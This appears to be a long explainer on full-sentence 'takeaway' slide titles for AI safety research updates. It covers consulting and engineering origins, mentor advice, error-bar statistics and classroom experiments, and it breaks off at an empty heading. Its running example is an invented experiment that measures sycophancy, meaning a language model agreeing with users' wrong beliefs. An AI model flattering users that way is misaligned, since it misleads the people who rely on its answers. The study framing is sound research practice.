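# Slide titles that state the finding in AI safety research updates

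## What a takeaway title is and where the practice came from

A takeaway title states, in a full sentence, the finding that the slide supports. A topic title, such as "Results" or "Background", only names a subject. Management consultants and engineers have long used their own versions of the full-sentence title, and junior AI safety researchers now get similar advice when they prepare slides for their supervisors.

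An invented slide shows the difference. A researcher gives a language model extra training on conversations in which an assistant politely corrects its user. The researcher asks the model 500 questions, each with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe, and counts how often the model agrees with the wrong answer. The slide has one bar chart, which shows 48% before the training and 31% after it. The chart measures sycophancy, the word Chua and Hughes use in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* for responses that match what the user believes instead of what is true.

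Suppose a slide is titled "Sycophancy results". In ten seconds, a reader learns only that somebody measured sycophancy. To learn the result, the reader has to find the axis label, work out whether a low bar is good, and compare the bars. If the title is instead "Training on polite corrections cut sycophantic answers from 48% to 31%", the reader learns in the same ten seconds what the researcher changed, which way the number moved and how far. The reader may also have time to question the word "cut", since two bars alone cannot show that the corrections, rather than the extra training, caused the drop.

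Slides like this one are used in research updates, the short, regular presentations of new results that a researcher gives to a mentor or team during a project. The mentor is the senior researcher who supervises the project and advises on the next experiments. Chua and Hughes, both former mentees of MATS, wrote their tips for weekly meetings of this kind. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established researchers, who supervise their projects over several months.

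People who teach chart design also use the name "takeaway title". Storytelling with Data's *transforming slide titles* describes an exercise of that name from a book by the firm's founder, Cole Nussbaumer Knaflic, then builds a similar one around a line chart of customer sentiment towards a software product. It gives the same chart four different titles, which point to customer service (the topic with the lowest ratings), the first quarter of 2019, the need for action, and a success. Each title directs the reader to a different part of the chart or sets a different mood for reading it. Writing a takeaway title therefore means choosing one of several findings that the chart could support.

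### The action title in consulting

Consultants call their version an action title. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from editing written reports. Barbara Minto joined the consulting firm McKinsey in 1963 and soon took over report editing, first in Cleveland and later in London. In *Barbara Minto*, McKinsey's profile of her, she says the problem with the reports was "the thinking, not the language." In one office after another, consultants jumbled findings and conclusions together, and neither led clearly to a recommendation.

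Her remedy was the pyramid principle, which puts the answer at the top and the support below it. Every point must summarise the points beneath it, and the points within a group must be of the same logical kind and in a logical order. Monash University's student guide, *Business paper using the Minto approach*, describes the usual structure as the main recommendation first, two to four grouped arguments under it and the detailed evidence at the bottom.

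Minto published the method in 1985 as *The Pyramid Principle: Logic in Writing and Thinking*. It is a method for prose, but it applies easily to slides. If the title is the top of a small pyramid and the chart is its base, the title has to summarise the chart, which "Revenue by region" does not do. The rule also helps authors check their own understanding, because someone who cannot write the summary may not yet know what the evidence shows. Minto values the pyramid as a tool "to help you find out what you think".

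Gene Zelazny, for many years McKinsey's director of visual communications, applied a similar order to charts in *Say It with Charts*. In a later and larger edition, *The Say It With Charts Complete Toolkit* (2006), Zelazny reduces all quantitative charts to five basic forms and gives steps for getting from data to one of them, starting with "Determine your message". The message comes first because a presenter comparing market shares needs a different chart from one showing growth over time, even if both start from the same sales figures. The book's second part, *Using Charts*, is a portfolio of 80 charts with fictitious data, which Zelazny gives message titles to reinforce the first step. *How to Create Persuasive Charts*, a part of the business book *Artful Persuasion*, contrasts the topic title "Sales by Product" with the message "Beer accounts for 60% of our sales", which a reader given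 only the topic title would have to search for.

Most consulting decks are confidential, but McKinsey's *USPS Future Business Model*, prepared for the US Postal Service (USPS) in March 2010, is public. Its first title after the contents page is a finding, "USPS is experiencing unprecedented losses", above a chart of yearly profit and loss since 2000. A later title, "Workforce costs continue to rise faster than inflation through 2020", is a forecast. Another title, which is closer to advice, is that USPS will have to pursue several kinds of "Fundamental Change" to close its remaining deficit. An action title can be a finding, a forecast or advice, but a takeaway title is always a finding.

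A common check on such a deck is to read only the titles, in order. Slideworks' *How to Write Slide Action Titles Like McKinsey (With Examples)*, a guide from a vendor whose writers used to work at McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, recommends drafting every title before building any slides, then reading the titles through for holes, repetitions and jumps in logic. If the titles alone do not make a coherent case, the presenter adds, moves or removes slides.

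The postal deck passes this test for most of its length. From the titles alone a reader can learn that the losses are unprecedented, and that they came from falling mail volume, a requirement to pre-fund retirees' health benefits, and limits on cost savings. The titles also show that with minimal action by management the yearly loss would reach $33 billion by 2020, that measures within the Postal Service's own control would bring it down to $15 billion, and that eliminating the rest would take more fundamental change. But then five slides in a row have topic titles, among them "Pricing opportunities for USPS" and "Service level opportunities for USPS". A reader couldn't guess from the latter that the slide lists a cut in mail delivery to three or five days a week, which is surely among the things they would most want to know. McKinsey may have meant these slides as lists of options, which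 have no single finding to state. But McKinsey's *Envisioning America's Future Postal Service* (2010), a shorter deck of the same date, ends on a slide titled "Closing perspective" and leaves its conclusion, that the law has to change, in the body.

Real decks also don't always follow the vendors' rules. Slideworks limits action titles to 15 words, but one title in the longer postal deck has 20.

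### The sentence headline in engineering and science

In engineering, the full-sentence title is called a sentence headline. Michael Alley, who taught engineering communication at Virginia Tech and later at Penn State, has promoted it since the early 2000s. In *Testing the Effect of Sentence Headlines in Teaching Slides* (2006), Alley, Schreiber and colleagues credit Robert Perry of the aerospace company Hughes Aircraft, who had argued for succinct sentence headlines since the 1960s. Larry Gottlieb followed Perry's example at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. By 2006 the sentence headline was standard there but rare elsewhere.

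Part of the reason was PowerPoint, whose default slide has a box for a short headline above a box for a bulleted list. Garner and Alley (2013), in *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension*, cite estimates that 65% of the slides in a sample of professional engineering and science presentations followed this pattern, as did 80% of a sample of slides that publishers supply with introductory psychology textbooks. Alley and Neeley (2005), in *Returning The Point To Powerpoint*, argue that a phrase with bullets under it works more as notes for the speaker than as help for the audience. They also report that many engineering students and faculty strongly resisted giving up this format.

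Alley's complaint about topic titles resembles Minto's about reports. In *The Craft of Scientific Presentations* (2013), Alley writes that the audience learns little during the talk from a headline such as "Background", and that the speaker can write one without first working out the main assertion. Most of the book's own section headings are full sentences, so a reader can pick up a good part of the argument from the table of contents.

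Alley's wider proposal is the assertion–evidence slide, which has a sentence headline at the top and mainly visual evidence for it below, such as a graph, photograph, diagram or a few words arranged to show a relation. For a classroom experiment, Alley and colleagues converted a slide from a university geology course that had the title "Diamonds in Australia" and five bullet points about discoveries, mines and marketing. They replaced the title with "During 1980s, Australia became the world’s largest producer of diamonds" and the bullets with a map of the deposits, labelled with short notes. Their format also limits the headline to two lines of bold sans serif type, starting in the upper left corner.

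They list several advantages of the headline. It orients the audience to the purpose of the slide, lets the presenter stress the most important detail, and makes the talk's assumptions explicit. It also helps the presenter choose evidence, because it is easier to judge whether a graph belongs on the slide when it has to support a specific sentence than when the title is a topic like "Diamonds in Australia", which would fit almost any fact about Australian diamonds.

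The action title and the sentence headline are nearly the same, but the slides beneath them differ. McKinsey's slide on the Postal Service's losses lists the causes in bullets next to the chart, and a reader can follow it without a speaker. An assertion–evidence slide leaves most of the explanation to the speaker. A reader commenting on Chua and Hughes's post recommends consulting slides as a model for AI safety researchers, partly because such slides can stand alone as documents. That comment isn't evidence that the AI safety advice came from consulting.

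Full-sentence titles are current advice in science too, including for meetings much smaller than a conference. The Levenstein Lab, a neuroscience group, asks new members in its handbook page *Presentations* to make every slide title the take-home message, written as a declarative sentence. Its bad example is "SI vs representational distance", which only repeats the axis labels, and its good example is "Representational distance increases with sleep". Under the lab's titles-only test, which is much like the consultants', someone who reads the titles in order should come away with the message of the talk. For formal talks, the lab also recommends starting at least two weeks ahead with slides that contain only titles, so that the author has to find the story early.

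### What the reader has to do with the title

Readers use the same kind of title for different purposes. McKinsey's client had to decide what to do about a deficit, and McKinsey's titles move from the size of the deficit towards the changes that would close it. A lecturer's titles help students learn. Another headline from the geology course, "Placer deposits arise from erosion of lode deposits", is settled knowledge, and nobody expects the students to look for flaws in it.

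A research talk is part teaching and part argument. *Rethinking the design of presentation slides* (Alley and Robertshaw, 2004) recommends sentence headlines for presenters who want to communicate and defend results. In *Effective Research Presentations* (2024), a set of slides for early-career researchers at the US Department of Energy, Alley judges a research presentation by how well the audience understands, remembers and believes it. That seems a fair standard for a conference talk about finished work.

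A takeaway title fits a research update less well. The result may be only a few days old, and the mentor is there partly to find out what is wrong with it, so a mentor who accepts the title right away isn't much help. Chua and Hughes want the people in the meeting to critique the experiment, since the researcher's conclusions might be mistaken. Levenstein Lab describes its lab meeting as a working meeting where the group discusses and interprets the plots together.

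The sycophancy chart could have a different title for each of these purposes. A consultant might write "Add polite corrections to the next model's training data", which goes straight to the decision. A lecturer might prefer "Models can learn to correct users instead of agreeing with them", which is easier to remember but omits the numbers and the method. "Training on polite corrections cut sycophantic answers from 48% to 31%" is the most useful to a mentor, who can ask whether the same amount of training on unrelated conversations would have caused as large a drop, whether the drop holds for other kinds of question, and whether the model now corrects users who were right.

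## What AI safety researchers advise for weekly updates

A mentor can only ask questions like these if the slides show enough of the experiment. Much of the advice from Chua and Hughes helps with this. Their post had appeared by January 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. At the time, Chua was working under Owain Evans and Hughes under Ethan Perez. They don't tell researchers in the post to put the finding in the slide title.

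### The deck that Chua and Hughes describe

Their deck starts with a summary slide containing a reminder of what the last meeting concluded, the week's results, what the researcher wants to discuss and, if there is room, a small plot. The agenda follows in order of priority, with the number of slides and minutes planned for each part, so the mentor knows whether there is time to go into detail.

In the experiments that follow, the researcher puts the prompt (the text given to the model) beside each chart, since the reader needs it to know what the chart measures. A long prompt can be shortened, with the full version at the back. The axis label names the metric and shows whether higher is better. Each bar has an error bar and its value printed on it. Chua and Hughes suggest three to five colours at most, typically for the model before the change, a control and the model after it. They also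 show some of their own slides that they now think are bad. One has so many bar charts that the message is hard to find, and another is a heatmap, which makes the audience trace each value along two axes.

A researcher who has tried ten setups should start with the best one, or the one the mentor would find most interesting. The others go in the backup slides, along with training details and simple baselines that might invalidate the result. The backup slides might also include a plot of results for different amounts of training data, because mentors often ask whether more data would help. The deck ends with proposed next steps and any requests, such as more computing power.

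### Where the rule about titles comes from

Chua and Hughes remark that takeaways can go on a slide if the plot stays readable, which treats a written takeaway as optional. This is the closest they come to a rule about titles. In the caption to one example slide, Chua describes using an arrow to summarise the takeaway from a long prompt. Another caption describes a plot as showing that more data does not help, which could be used as a slide title almost unchanged.

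In a comment on the post, a reader states the rule explicitly, recommending sentences or verbs in titles and calling noun titles like "Summary" and "Discussion" low value. The comment is a friendly correction, since someone following the post closely might well title the opening slide "Summary".

Even a title that follows the comment's advice may not state the takeaway. "We measured sycophancy in three models" is a sentence with a verb, but the reader still has to look at the chart for the result. One can reasonably infer that titles should state the takeaway by combining the comment with the post's advice to start with the most important message, but the consultants and engineers who use action titles and sentence headlines have a much more explicit rule.

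### Why a mentor wants the result early

The post's best argument for takeaway titles is one that Chua and Hughes make about the summary slide. A mentor who manages several projects and people will have forgotten some of the context, and needs to know early on whether the experiment worked. If it did, the mentor will think about sanity checks, control experiments and whether the result extends to other setups. If it failed, the mentor will try to work out why, and might suggest better training data or a different prompt. With a takeaway title, the mentor knows which of these to focus on before reading the chart.

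In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) describes the same meeting from the mentor's side, setting out the norms for projects he supervises outside Anthropic, the AI company where he worked. He asks for slides by default because he finds them easier to pay attention to than a purely spoken account or a text-heavy document, though he adds that supervisors vary. He wants plots, tables or other concrete results, since people looking at them can notice problems that a general discussion would miss. He also wants a list of questions and a ranked list of next steps, because others at the meeting know less about the project than the person running it and find it easier to rank proposals than to come up with them. Early agenda items tend to take more than their share of the time, so he suggests either planning the minutes for each item or putting the most important ones first.

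Perez also says he often forgets the specifics of an experiment. When he reads an update on Slack, one or two missing details about how the experiment was run can leave him unable to interpret the result, and he may not see the clarification for 12 hours or more. A takeaway title such as "Sycophancy fell by 9.8 points" is little help to a mentor who can't remember how the team measures sycophancy, so the slide also needs the prompt.

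Perez's advice is very good evidence of what Perez wants from an update. One reader's preferences matter more here than they would for a conference talk, because an update often has one main reader, and a junior researcher can ask that reader what they want. But these researchers' advice is weak evidence that a practice works in general. None of them compared meetings with and without takeaway titles, or measured whether mentors understood more or gave better feedback. Their views also aren't independent, since Hughes works with Perez. And people who do well in a field tend to recommend their own habits, including any that made no difference.

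### What the error bars allow the title to claim

For a rate such as the share of sycophantic answers, Chua and Hughes estimate the standard error as SE = √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the rate and N is the number of samples. The 95% confidence interval is then p ± 1.96 × SE. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

They use 51.4% and 41.6% as examples of values to print on the bars. Suppose these are the rates of sycophantic answers before and after training, each measured on a separate random sample of questions. With 100 questions in each sample, the standard errors are 5.0 and 4.9 points, so each bar has a margin of nearly 10 points. (A real count out of 100 would give a whole percentage, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

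A title about the drop, however, is a claim about the difference between the bars. The reader who asked for verbs in titles also advised putting the error bar on that difference. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 7.0 points here. The drop is therefore 9.8 points with a margin of about 13.8, so the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 4 points to a fall of almost 24. With 1,000 questions per sample, the margin shrinks to about 4.4 points, and the fall is probably between 5 and 14. The table also includes an invented null result, in which the rate after training is 50.9%.

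| Questions per sample | Before and after | Change, with 95% margin | A title the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.4%, 41.6% | −9.8 ± 13.8 points | "Sycophancy may have fallen, but 100 questions are too few to tell" |
| 1,000 | 51.4%, 41.6% | −9.8 ± 4.4 points | "Sycophantic answers fell by 9.8 points (±4.4) after training" |
| 1,000 | 51.4%, 50.9% | −0.5 ± 4.4 points | "Training changed sycophancy by less than 5 points, if at all" |

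The first and third titles lead to different next steps. After the first, the obvious step is to run more questions. After the third, more questions would probably be a waste, and the mentor can ask why the training did so little. "Training had no effect on sycophancy" would not distinguish the two cases. With only 100 questions, the same half-point change would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a large effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. A null result needs a careful title, especially if one agrees with Perez that an experiment is a win whenever the team learns something from it.

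Perez's rule of thumb is to use at least 300 examples for a clean signal, and he considers 1,000 pretty safe. With 300 per sample, sycophancy in this example drops by 9.8 points with a margin of 7.9, just enough to say that it fell. But the error bars on the two rates (45.7% to 57.1% and 36.0% to 47.2%) overlap. A mentor who looks only at whether the bars overlap would reject a title that the data support, which is a good reason to show the margin on the difference, as the commenter advises.

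Researchers often ask the model the same questions before and after training. The samples are then paired, so the formula for independent samples no longer applies. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 15 went from a sycophantic answer to an honest one, 5 went the other way, and the rest stayed the same. That is a 10-point drop with a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so even 100 questions can support a claim that sycophancy fell.

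These margins only account for chance in the choice of questions. Chua and Hughes call their formula a heuristic because results can also vary with the wording of the prompt and with the random seed, which controls random parts of a run, such as the order of the training data. A title based on one trained model and one prompt applies only to that model and prompt until someone repeats the experiment.

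Their advice to show the best setup first can also put a chance result in the title. If a researcher tries ten setups that do nothing, and the comparisons are independent, there is about a 22% chance that at least one shows a drop larger than its 95% margin of error. So the title should include the number of setups tried ("The best of ten setups cut sycophancy by 9.8 points"), or the researcher should run the best setup again on new questions before the meeting.

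### How much time the slides deserve

The slides took Chua one to two days to make at first, and still took half a day with practice. Chua thinks it was worth it, partly because experiments only matter if people understand them, and partly because making the slides improved the experiments. Large error bars on a plot showed that Chua needed more samples, and laying out the comparison sometimes revealed a missing control.

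The commenter who wanted verbs in titles thinks crummy slides are fine. Slides are there to serve the researcher, in this view, so the researcher shouldn't spend an hour to save the audience five minutes. Whether the hour is worthwhile depends on the size of the audience, since it saves five minutes in total with a single mentor but a full hour at a meeting of twelve people. It also depends on how much a mentor's time is worth compared with a junior researcher's, which neither side of the disagreement tries to estimate.

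Chua and the commenter are partly talking about different benefits. The commenter considers the audience's time, while much of what Chua describes is the researcher finding mistakes before the meeting. If a day of work on slides reveals that an experiment lacks a control, that day was also research, though the researcher might have noticed the gap in an hour with a rough plot.

Perez seems closer to the commenter's view. He thinks preparing an agenda can take as little as five to ten minutes, or up to an hour if it needs more explanation or plotting. In his rough list of what makes a strong collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and only 5% to communicating clearly. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez recommend keeping a page of notes for each experiment, where the team quickly dumps figures and thoughts. The notes can be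 messy as long as close collaborators can follow them, and the researcher goes back to them when making slides for the mentor.

This dispute has little bearing on takeaway titles, which work just as well on rough slides as on polished ones. Titles are also among the easiest parts of a slide to improve, and rewriting ten of them might take 15 minutes. If one takes much longer than the rest, the researcher may not yet know what the experiment found.

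### Saying the point, and leaving enough to check

A supervisor writing on LessWrong about feedback to junior colleagues describes reading draft sections with many paragraphs and five to ten figures, and being unable to tell what the point is. When asked, the junior researcher gives a clear, concise answer. The supervisor estimates that around half of these people already knew what they wanted to say and just hadn't written it down. The supervisor advises putting that answer somewhere prominent and moving anything that distracts from it into footnotes or an appendix. The advice is about written drafts, but on a slide the most prominent place is the title.

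The same supervisor warns against taking this too far. A main claim can need a lot of context to be understood, and a figure that shows only the claim is a bare assertion. If one sentence can summarise everything in a figure, the researcher has probably cut too much, or might as well write the sentence instead.

This is a problem for the simplest takeaway slides. If the title gives both numbers from a two-bar chart with no error bars, the chart adds nothing that a mentor could use to challenge the title. Adding the prompt, error bars and control that Chua and Hughes ask for makes the chart worth showing. A researcher could test a slide by covering the title and checking whether anything else on the slide could prove it wrong.

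Titles that state the finding also make results easier to locate later. *Notes* (Tan, 2026), a collection of short posts by an AI safety researcher, recommends giving each piece of knowledge a "handle", a short phrase or sentence that helps recall the details. In Tan's experience, the best handles often look like important takeaways, with plain summaries as a fallback. Chua and Hughes keep a single deck per project and add the newest slides at the front, so after a few months it may contain dozens of charts. An old result would be hard to find in that deck if many of the slides were titled "Results".

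By mid-2026 some researchers were having AI write the first draft of their experiment reports. In *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, posted on 6 July 2026, Tan describes giving an experiment to an AI agent, which runs it from start to finish on a rented computer and writes a report. Tan says each report should have one headline result and make sense to a reader who knows the field but not the experiment. Tan finds that AI-written reports include many unnecessary details by default, and gets better ones by asking for the empirical result first, then enough detail to understand what the agent did, then the interpretation.

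The order is useful for slides too, because it separates what happened from what it might mean. A result such as "Sycophantic answers fell by 9.8 points" goes at the top of such a report, and an interpretation such as "The model learned to value honesty" goes at the end, if anywhere. The interpretation would also make a poor takeaway title for a chart of answer rates.

If an agent can draft the report, it can presumably draft the slides and titles too, and Chua's half a day should shrink. But Tan already spends more time reviewing the work than on any other part. When a complicated result needs close study, Tan asks for a single file of code that reproduces the headline finding, then reads all of it and runs it. Most of Tan's work is exploratory, so Tan checks many other results only briefly for major errors, and checks them fully later if something comes to depend on them. A researcher who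 copies a headline from one of these reports into a slide title should tell the mentor which kind of check the result has had.

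## Classroom experiments on full-sentence slide titles

The evidence for takeaway titles so far is advice from people who use them. Engineering educators have also tested full-sentence titles on audiences, mostly students. Nearly all of these experiments changed the rest of the slide along with the title, so it takes some work to isolate the title's effect.

### Recall in a geology course

Alley and colleagues came closest to testing the title alone, in the geology course that supplied the slide on Australian diamonds. The same instructor taught the last part of the course, about 100 slides over five class periods, to four sections of students in different semesters. The 402 students in the first two sections saw her original slides, about 80% of which had phrase headlines. The 337 students in the other two saw versions with sentence headlines.

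The comparison used 15 exam questions about facts that appeared in the headline of the new slide but in the body of the old one. Students who saw the sentence headlines answered 79% correctly, compared with 69% for students who saw the old slides, a difference significant at the 0.001 level. One question asked how much of the earth's crust is iron. When the figure was the first bullet on a slide titled "Iron", 46% of students recalled it, compared with 63% when it was in the headline.

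The ten-point gain overstates the benefit of replacing a phrase headline with a sentence. Only ten of the 15 questions compare the two, because the old slides for the other five had a question as a headline or no headline. Replacing those slides produced the two largest gains, of 34 points each. On the ten questions with phrase headlines on the old slides, the average rose from 73% to 80.5%. There were also only 12 different questions, since three appear twice with different sections of students.

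Nobody assigned the students to sections at random, but the later sections don't seem to have been stronger. On 40 questions repeated from earlier tests, they did somewhat worse than the sections with the old slides. A bigger worry is that scores varied a lot for no clear reason. Both later sections saw the same sentence-headline slide for one question, yet 63% of one section and 86% of the other answered it correctly. That 23-point gap is about three times the average gain from replacing a phrase with a sentence.

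The headlines also had larger, bolder type than the body text, which would make any fact easier to notice. The instructor posted the slides online after class, so some of the effect may come from students revising from them. Alley and colleagues call for tests that separate the effect of the headline from that of the typography and the rest of the slide.

They also compared answers to 23 questions about material that both versions presented in much the same way. Scores were 73% and 74% for body text, and 86% and 87% for images. The sentence headline helped students remember the information in it but made little difference to how well they remembered the rest of the slide. A journal article from the same year, *How the Design of Headlines in Presentation Slides Affects Audience Retention*, describes the same experiment, so it does not add a second result.

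### The MRI experiment

Garner and Alley ran a better-controlled experiment, but it tested the whole assertion–evidence design. They randomly assigned 110 engineering undergraduates to one of two slide decks explaining how magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) detects tumours. Of these students, 51 saw slides with topic titles and bullet lists, some with graphics, and 59 saw assertion–evidence slides. Both groups heard the same eight-minute recording. Immediately afterwards, the students wrote an essay on the process, rated their mental effort and took a multiple-choice test. About a week later, 95 of them took an unexpected second test.

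| Measure | Bulleted slides | Assertion–evidence slides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, out of 15 | 6.73 | 9.39 | p < 0.001, d = 0.81 |
| Misconceptions per essay | 1.54 | 0.98 | p < 0.01, d = 0.47 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.61 | 3.01 | p < 0.01, d = 0.50 |
| Immediate test: facts, out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.80 | not significant |
| Immediate test: processes, out of 4 | 3.23 | 3.47 | not significant |
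| Immediate test: inferences, out of 2 | 0.86 | 1.32 | p < 0.01 |
| Delayed test, out of 10 | 5.52 | 7.77 | p < 0.001, d = 0.89 |

Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. The figure for the essay looks slightly too high. The usual formula, which pools the spread of both groups, gives about 0.71 from the published averages and standard deviations, which is still a substantial effect for eight minutes of slides.

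The groups did not differ overall on the immediate multiple-choice test. The assertion–evidence group did better only on the two questions that required an inference. This group rated its prior knowledge of MRI higher (2.87 against 2.24 on a seven-point scale), which could have helped it, although the ratings did not correlate with later scores.

The larger problem for judging the effect of titles is that the slides also differed in other ways. The bulleted slides averaged 41.5 words and the assertion–evidence slides 21.2. Relevant graphics appeared on 64% of the bulleted slides and on all of the assertion–evidence slides. On eight assertion–evidence slides, parts of the graphic appeared as the narrator mentioned them, while the bulleted slides showed everything at once. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. A university teaching centre nevertheless credited the headline,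 titling its summary of the experiment *In PowerPoint, It's the Headline that Makes the Difference*.

### Why a sentence might help

Garner and Alley base their explanation on research into multimedia learning, much of it by the psychologist Richard Mayer. According to this research, people process words and pictures differently and can hold only a little of either in mind at once. Someone who reads a bullet list while listening to a speaker has to handle two competing streams of words. A diagram competes less with the speaker's words and can add to them.

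Garner and Alley apply six principles from this research. The most relevant to titles is signalling, the principle that people learn better when they get cues about how the material is organised. The title "The RF transceiver" identifies which part of the machine is coming up, but a sentence about what the transceiver does also helps the audience know what to look for in the diagram. A sentence headline also helps the author choose what belongs on the slide, which serves the coherence principle of leaving out inessential material.

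Garner and Alley argue that a sentence headline reinforces the speech without duplicating it, because a headline summarises about ten spoken sentences on average. For a short headline, that seems a plausible answer to the concern that the audience has more to read while the speaker is talking.

But most of the other principles concern the body of the slide: using pictures, putting labels close to them, and not printing what the speaker is saying. The theory would therefore predict better essays from students shown the assertion–evidence deck even if every slide had a topic title.

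### The 2011 paper and the animated bullets

An earlier conference paper by Garner, Alley and colleagues (2011), *Assertion-Evidence Slides Appear to Lead to Better Comprehension and Recall*, also used a talk on MRI. It almost certainly reports on different students, because the groups had 55 and 56 students instead of 51 and 59, the talk lasted just over six minutes instead of eight, and the test put the essay questions last instead of first.

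The conference talk seems to have included newer data than the printed 2011 paper. *Assertion-evidence Slides Appear to Lead to Better Comprehension and recall* (2011), a post on ASEE ELD's blog by engineering librarians, gives the talk's essay scores as 42% and 59%. Those are closer to the 2013 results (45% and 63%) than to the printed 2011 ones (49% and 56%). The talk should therefore not count as a third experiment, which leaves two with 221 students in total.

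The printed 2011 results are much weaker. The assertion–evidence group scored 9.24 out of 16.5 on the essay questions, against 8.01 for the bullet group. The difference missed the usual threshold for significance even on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction (p = 0.078). On the test a week later, the assertion–evidence group did significantly better on a combined score from three of the five questions about concepts (p = 0.038). The bullet group was ahead by a point or two on the other two questions.

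As in the geology course, people remembered information better when it was on their slides. Garner and colleagues asked about two statistics that the narrator read to everyone but only the bulleted slides displayed. The bullet group recalled 69% of them and the assertion–evidence group 39%. Each group recalled 87% of the statistics that were on both sets of slides.

The paper's title originally included this finding. The title of an earlier abstract by Garner and colleagues begins "Common-Practice Slides Lead to Better Short-Term Recall of Simple Statistics", then gives the advantage of assertion–evidence slides for key ideas. The published title mentions only that advantage.

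A follow-up by Wolfe, Alley and Garner (2012), *High-quality Visual Evidence on Presentation Slides May Offset the Negative Effects*, addressed one of the confounds by animating the bullets too, so that the text appeared in stages. Fifty students saw assertion–evidence slides and 48 saw the animated bullets, with the same narration. The abstract was written before the essays were scored, so it doesn't report their results. But according to the paper's full title, surplus text and topic titles cause the negative effects and good visuals may offset them, which suggests that the bulleted slides did better than expected from their design. If good graphics can make up for a topic title, full-sentence titles probably weren't the main cause of the earlier gains.

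### Does writing the title help the presenter?

Minto and Alley both argue that authors find out whether they have a point when they have to state it. This could be true even if the audience gained nothing. In *Slide structure can influence the presenter's understanding of the presentation's content* (2016), Garner and Alley tested the idea by asking 120 engineering students to make slides that would teach others how MRI works. They told 59 to make assertion–evidence slides and let the other 61 choose a structure. More than 80% of those 61 used topic titles with subtopics below. On a surprise test within 24 hours, the assertion–evidence group understood the material significantly better (p < 0.05).

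The advantage was small, with scores of 4.1 and 3.8 on a six-point scale, according to WAC Clearinghouse's teaching slides *designing effective presentations*. Writing the headlines was only part of the task, since these students also had to find or draw visual evidence. In an earlier conference paper describing an experiment of this kind, Aippersbach and Alley (2013) expected both activities to help, because choosing the main message separates it from secondary details and making a picture forces the presenter to connect the parts of a process.

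An independent test, *Assertion evidence versus traditional PowerPoint* (Alsager Alzayed and Alzamel, 2022), did not find the same benefit. In it, 108 engineering students at Kuwait University designed slides in one format or the other. The assertion–evidence group reported a lower workload, but the format made no difference to understanding, motivation or confidence in their own ability. It is hard to say whether writing sentence headlines improves understanding, given one small positive result from the format's developers and one null result from outside researchers.

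Experience from teaching the format gives Minto's argument some support. Wolfe, Reineke and Stump (2026), in *Breaking from PowerPoint's Defaults*, report that some students in their earlier workshops adopted the pictures but left out the sentences. Some of these students found it hard to sum up a slide in a sentence, sometimes because they didn't fully understand its content. So a missing headline can be a sign that the presenter doesn't fully understand the slide, even if writing one doesn't fix that.

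The same authors then compared 27 decks by chemistry students, nine from each of three years. After a revised workshop with homework on the students' own slides, blind raters scored the coherence of individual slides at 3.1 out of 4, compared with 2.2 with no workshop. The organisation of the whole talk hardly changed (2.8 against 2.7). These results suggest that good titles don't automatically produce a good storyline, and that it is necessary to read the titles in order as a separate step, as consultants do.

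### Tests by other researchers

Most of the experiments that favour sentence headlines come from Alley and his collaborators. But Garner and Alley cite one by another group, in which medical students scored higher after a lecture on shock whose slides had sentence headings, arrows on the graphics and less text. That experiment compared the revised lecture with the previous year's, and again the whole slide design changed.

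The most direct challenge to the theory behind the format is *When more isn't better* (Schmidt, Dukewich and colleagues, 2025), in which 65 adults watched three ten-minute videos on perception. Each person saw one video with slides that followed the multimedia principles, one with plain bullet points and one with only a static title slide. The researchers rotated the topics among the formats and registered their analysis plan in advance. Average scores were 7.00, 6.78 and 6.63 out of 10, with no significant difference, though people found the richer slides more engaging.

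Schmidt and colleagues think earlier experiments may have favoured rich slides because researchers wrote the narration for those slides, then removed the pictures to make the comparison version. Schmidt and colleagues wrote their own scripts separately from the slides. The criticism applies to the 2011 MRI experiment, whose script was developed from the assertion–evidence version. Garner and colleagues thought this put assertion–evidence slides at a disadvantage, because the bullet group heard a more focused talk than a typical user of bullets would have written. Both effects are possible, and the experiment can't show which was larger.

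The 2025 result makes it harder to assume that a design which follows the multimedia principles will improve learning. It does not refute the MRI experiments, because the topics and tests were different and 65 people are too few to rule out a small effect. It also provides little evidence about titles, which the researchers did not set out to vary.

### Learning a fact and finding a fault

Only one of these lines of research studied something close to a research talk. In a pilot study by Wolfe, Shanmugaraj and colleagues (2024), *Advancing the Knowledge Base on Effective Presentation Slide Design*, graduate students presented advanced research to experts. According to WAC Clearinghouse's teaching slides, talks in the assertion–evidence format got an average rating of 5.2 out of 6, against 4.7 for traditional ones. But a high rating doesn't mean that the audience examined the result well,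 since a clear and confident presentation of a mistaken finding might get one too.

The iron slide from the geology course shows how remembering a headline differs from checking it. The original bullet gave iron's share of the earth's crust as 5.6%. The new headline began "Iron ores make up 5.6% of the earth's crust", which is wrong because most of that iron is spread through ordinary rock and isn't ore. The exam tested only the amount of iron, so students who remembered the number got the mark whether or not they noticed the error. Recall rose by 17 points, so the headline succeeded by that measure. A mentor who remembered the headline but missed the error would have failed at the main task, which is to check the claim.

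Alley and colleagues suggest showing a question as the headline, discussing the slide, and then bringing in the sentence, so that the audience looks at the evidence first. They suggested this for hostile audiences and class participation, but a researcher could do the same with a mentor when a result is in doubt.

None of these experiments tested whether takeaway titles help or hinder a mentor who is reviewing research. To test this, researchers would have to plant a flaw, such as a missing control, in a set of research slides. They would show half the reviewers a takeaway title and half a topic title, keep everything else on the slide the same, and count how many in each group found the flaw.

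## When the title says more than the plot shows

A mentor who reads a takeaway title sees the researcher's conclusion before the evidence. If that makes the mentor less likely to find a fault in the plot, the title defeats much of the purpose of the meeting. The closest tests of this effect used news charts and medical abstracts, and their results at first seem to disagree.

### Titles that cover half of the chart

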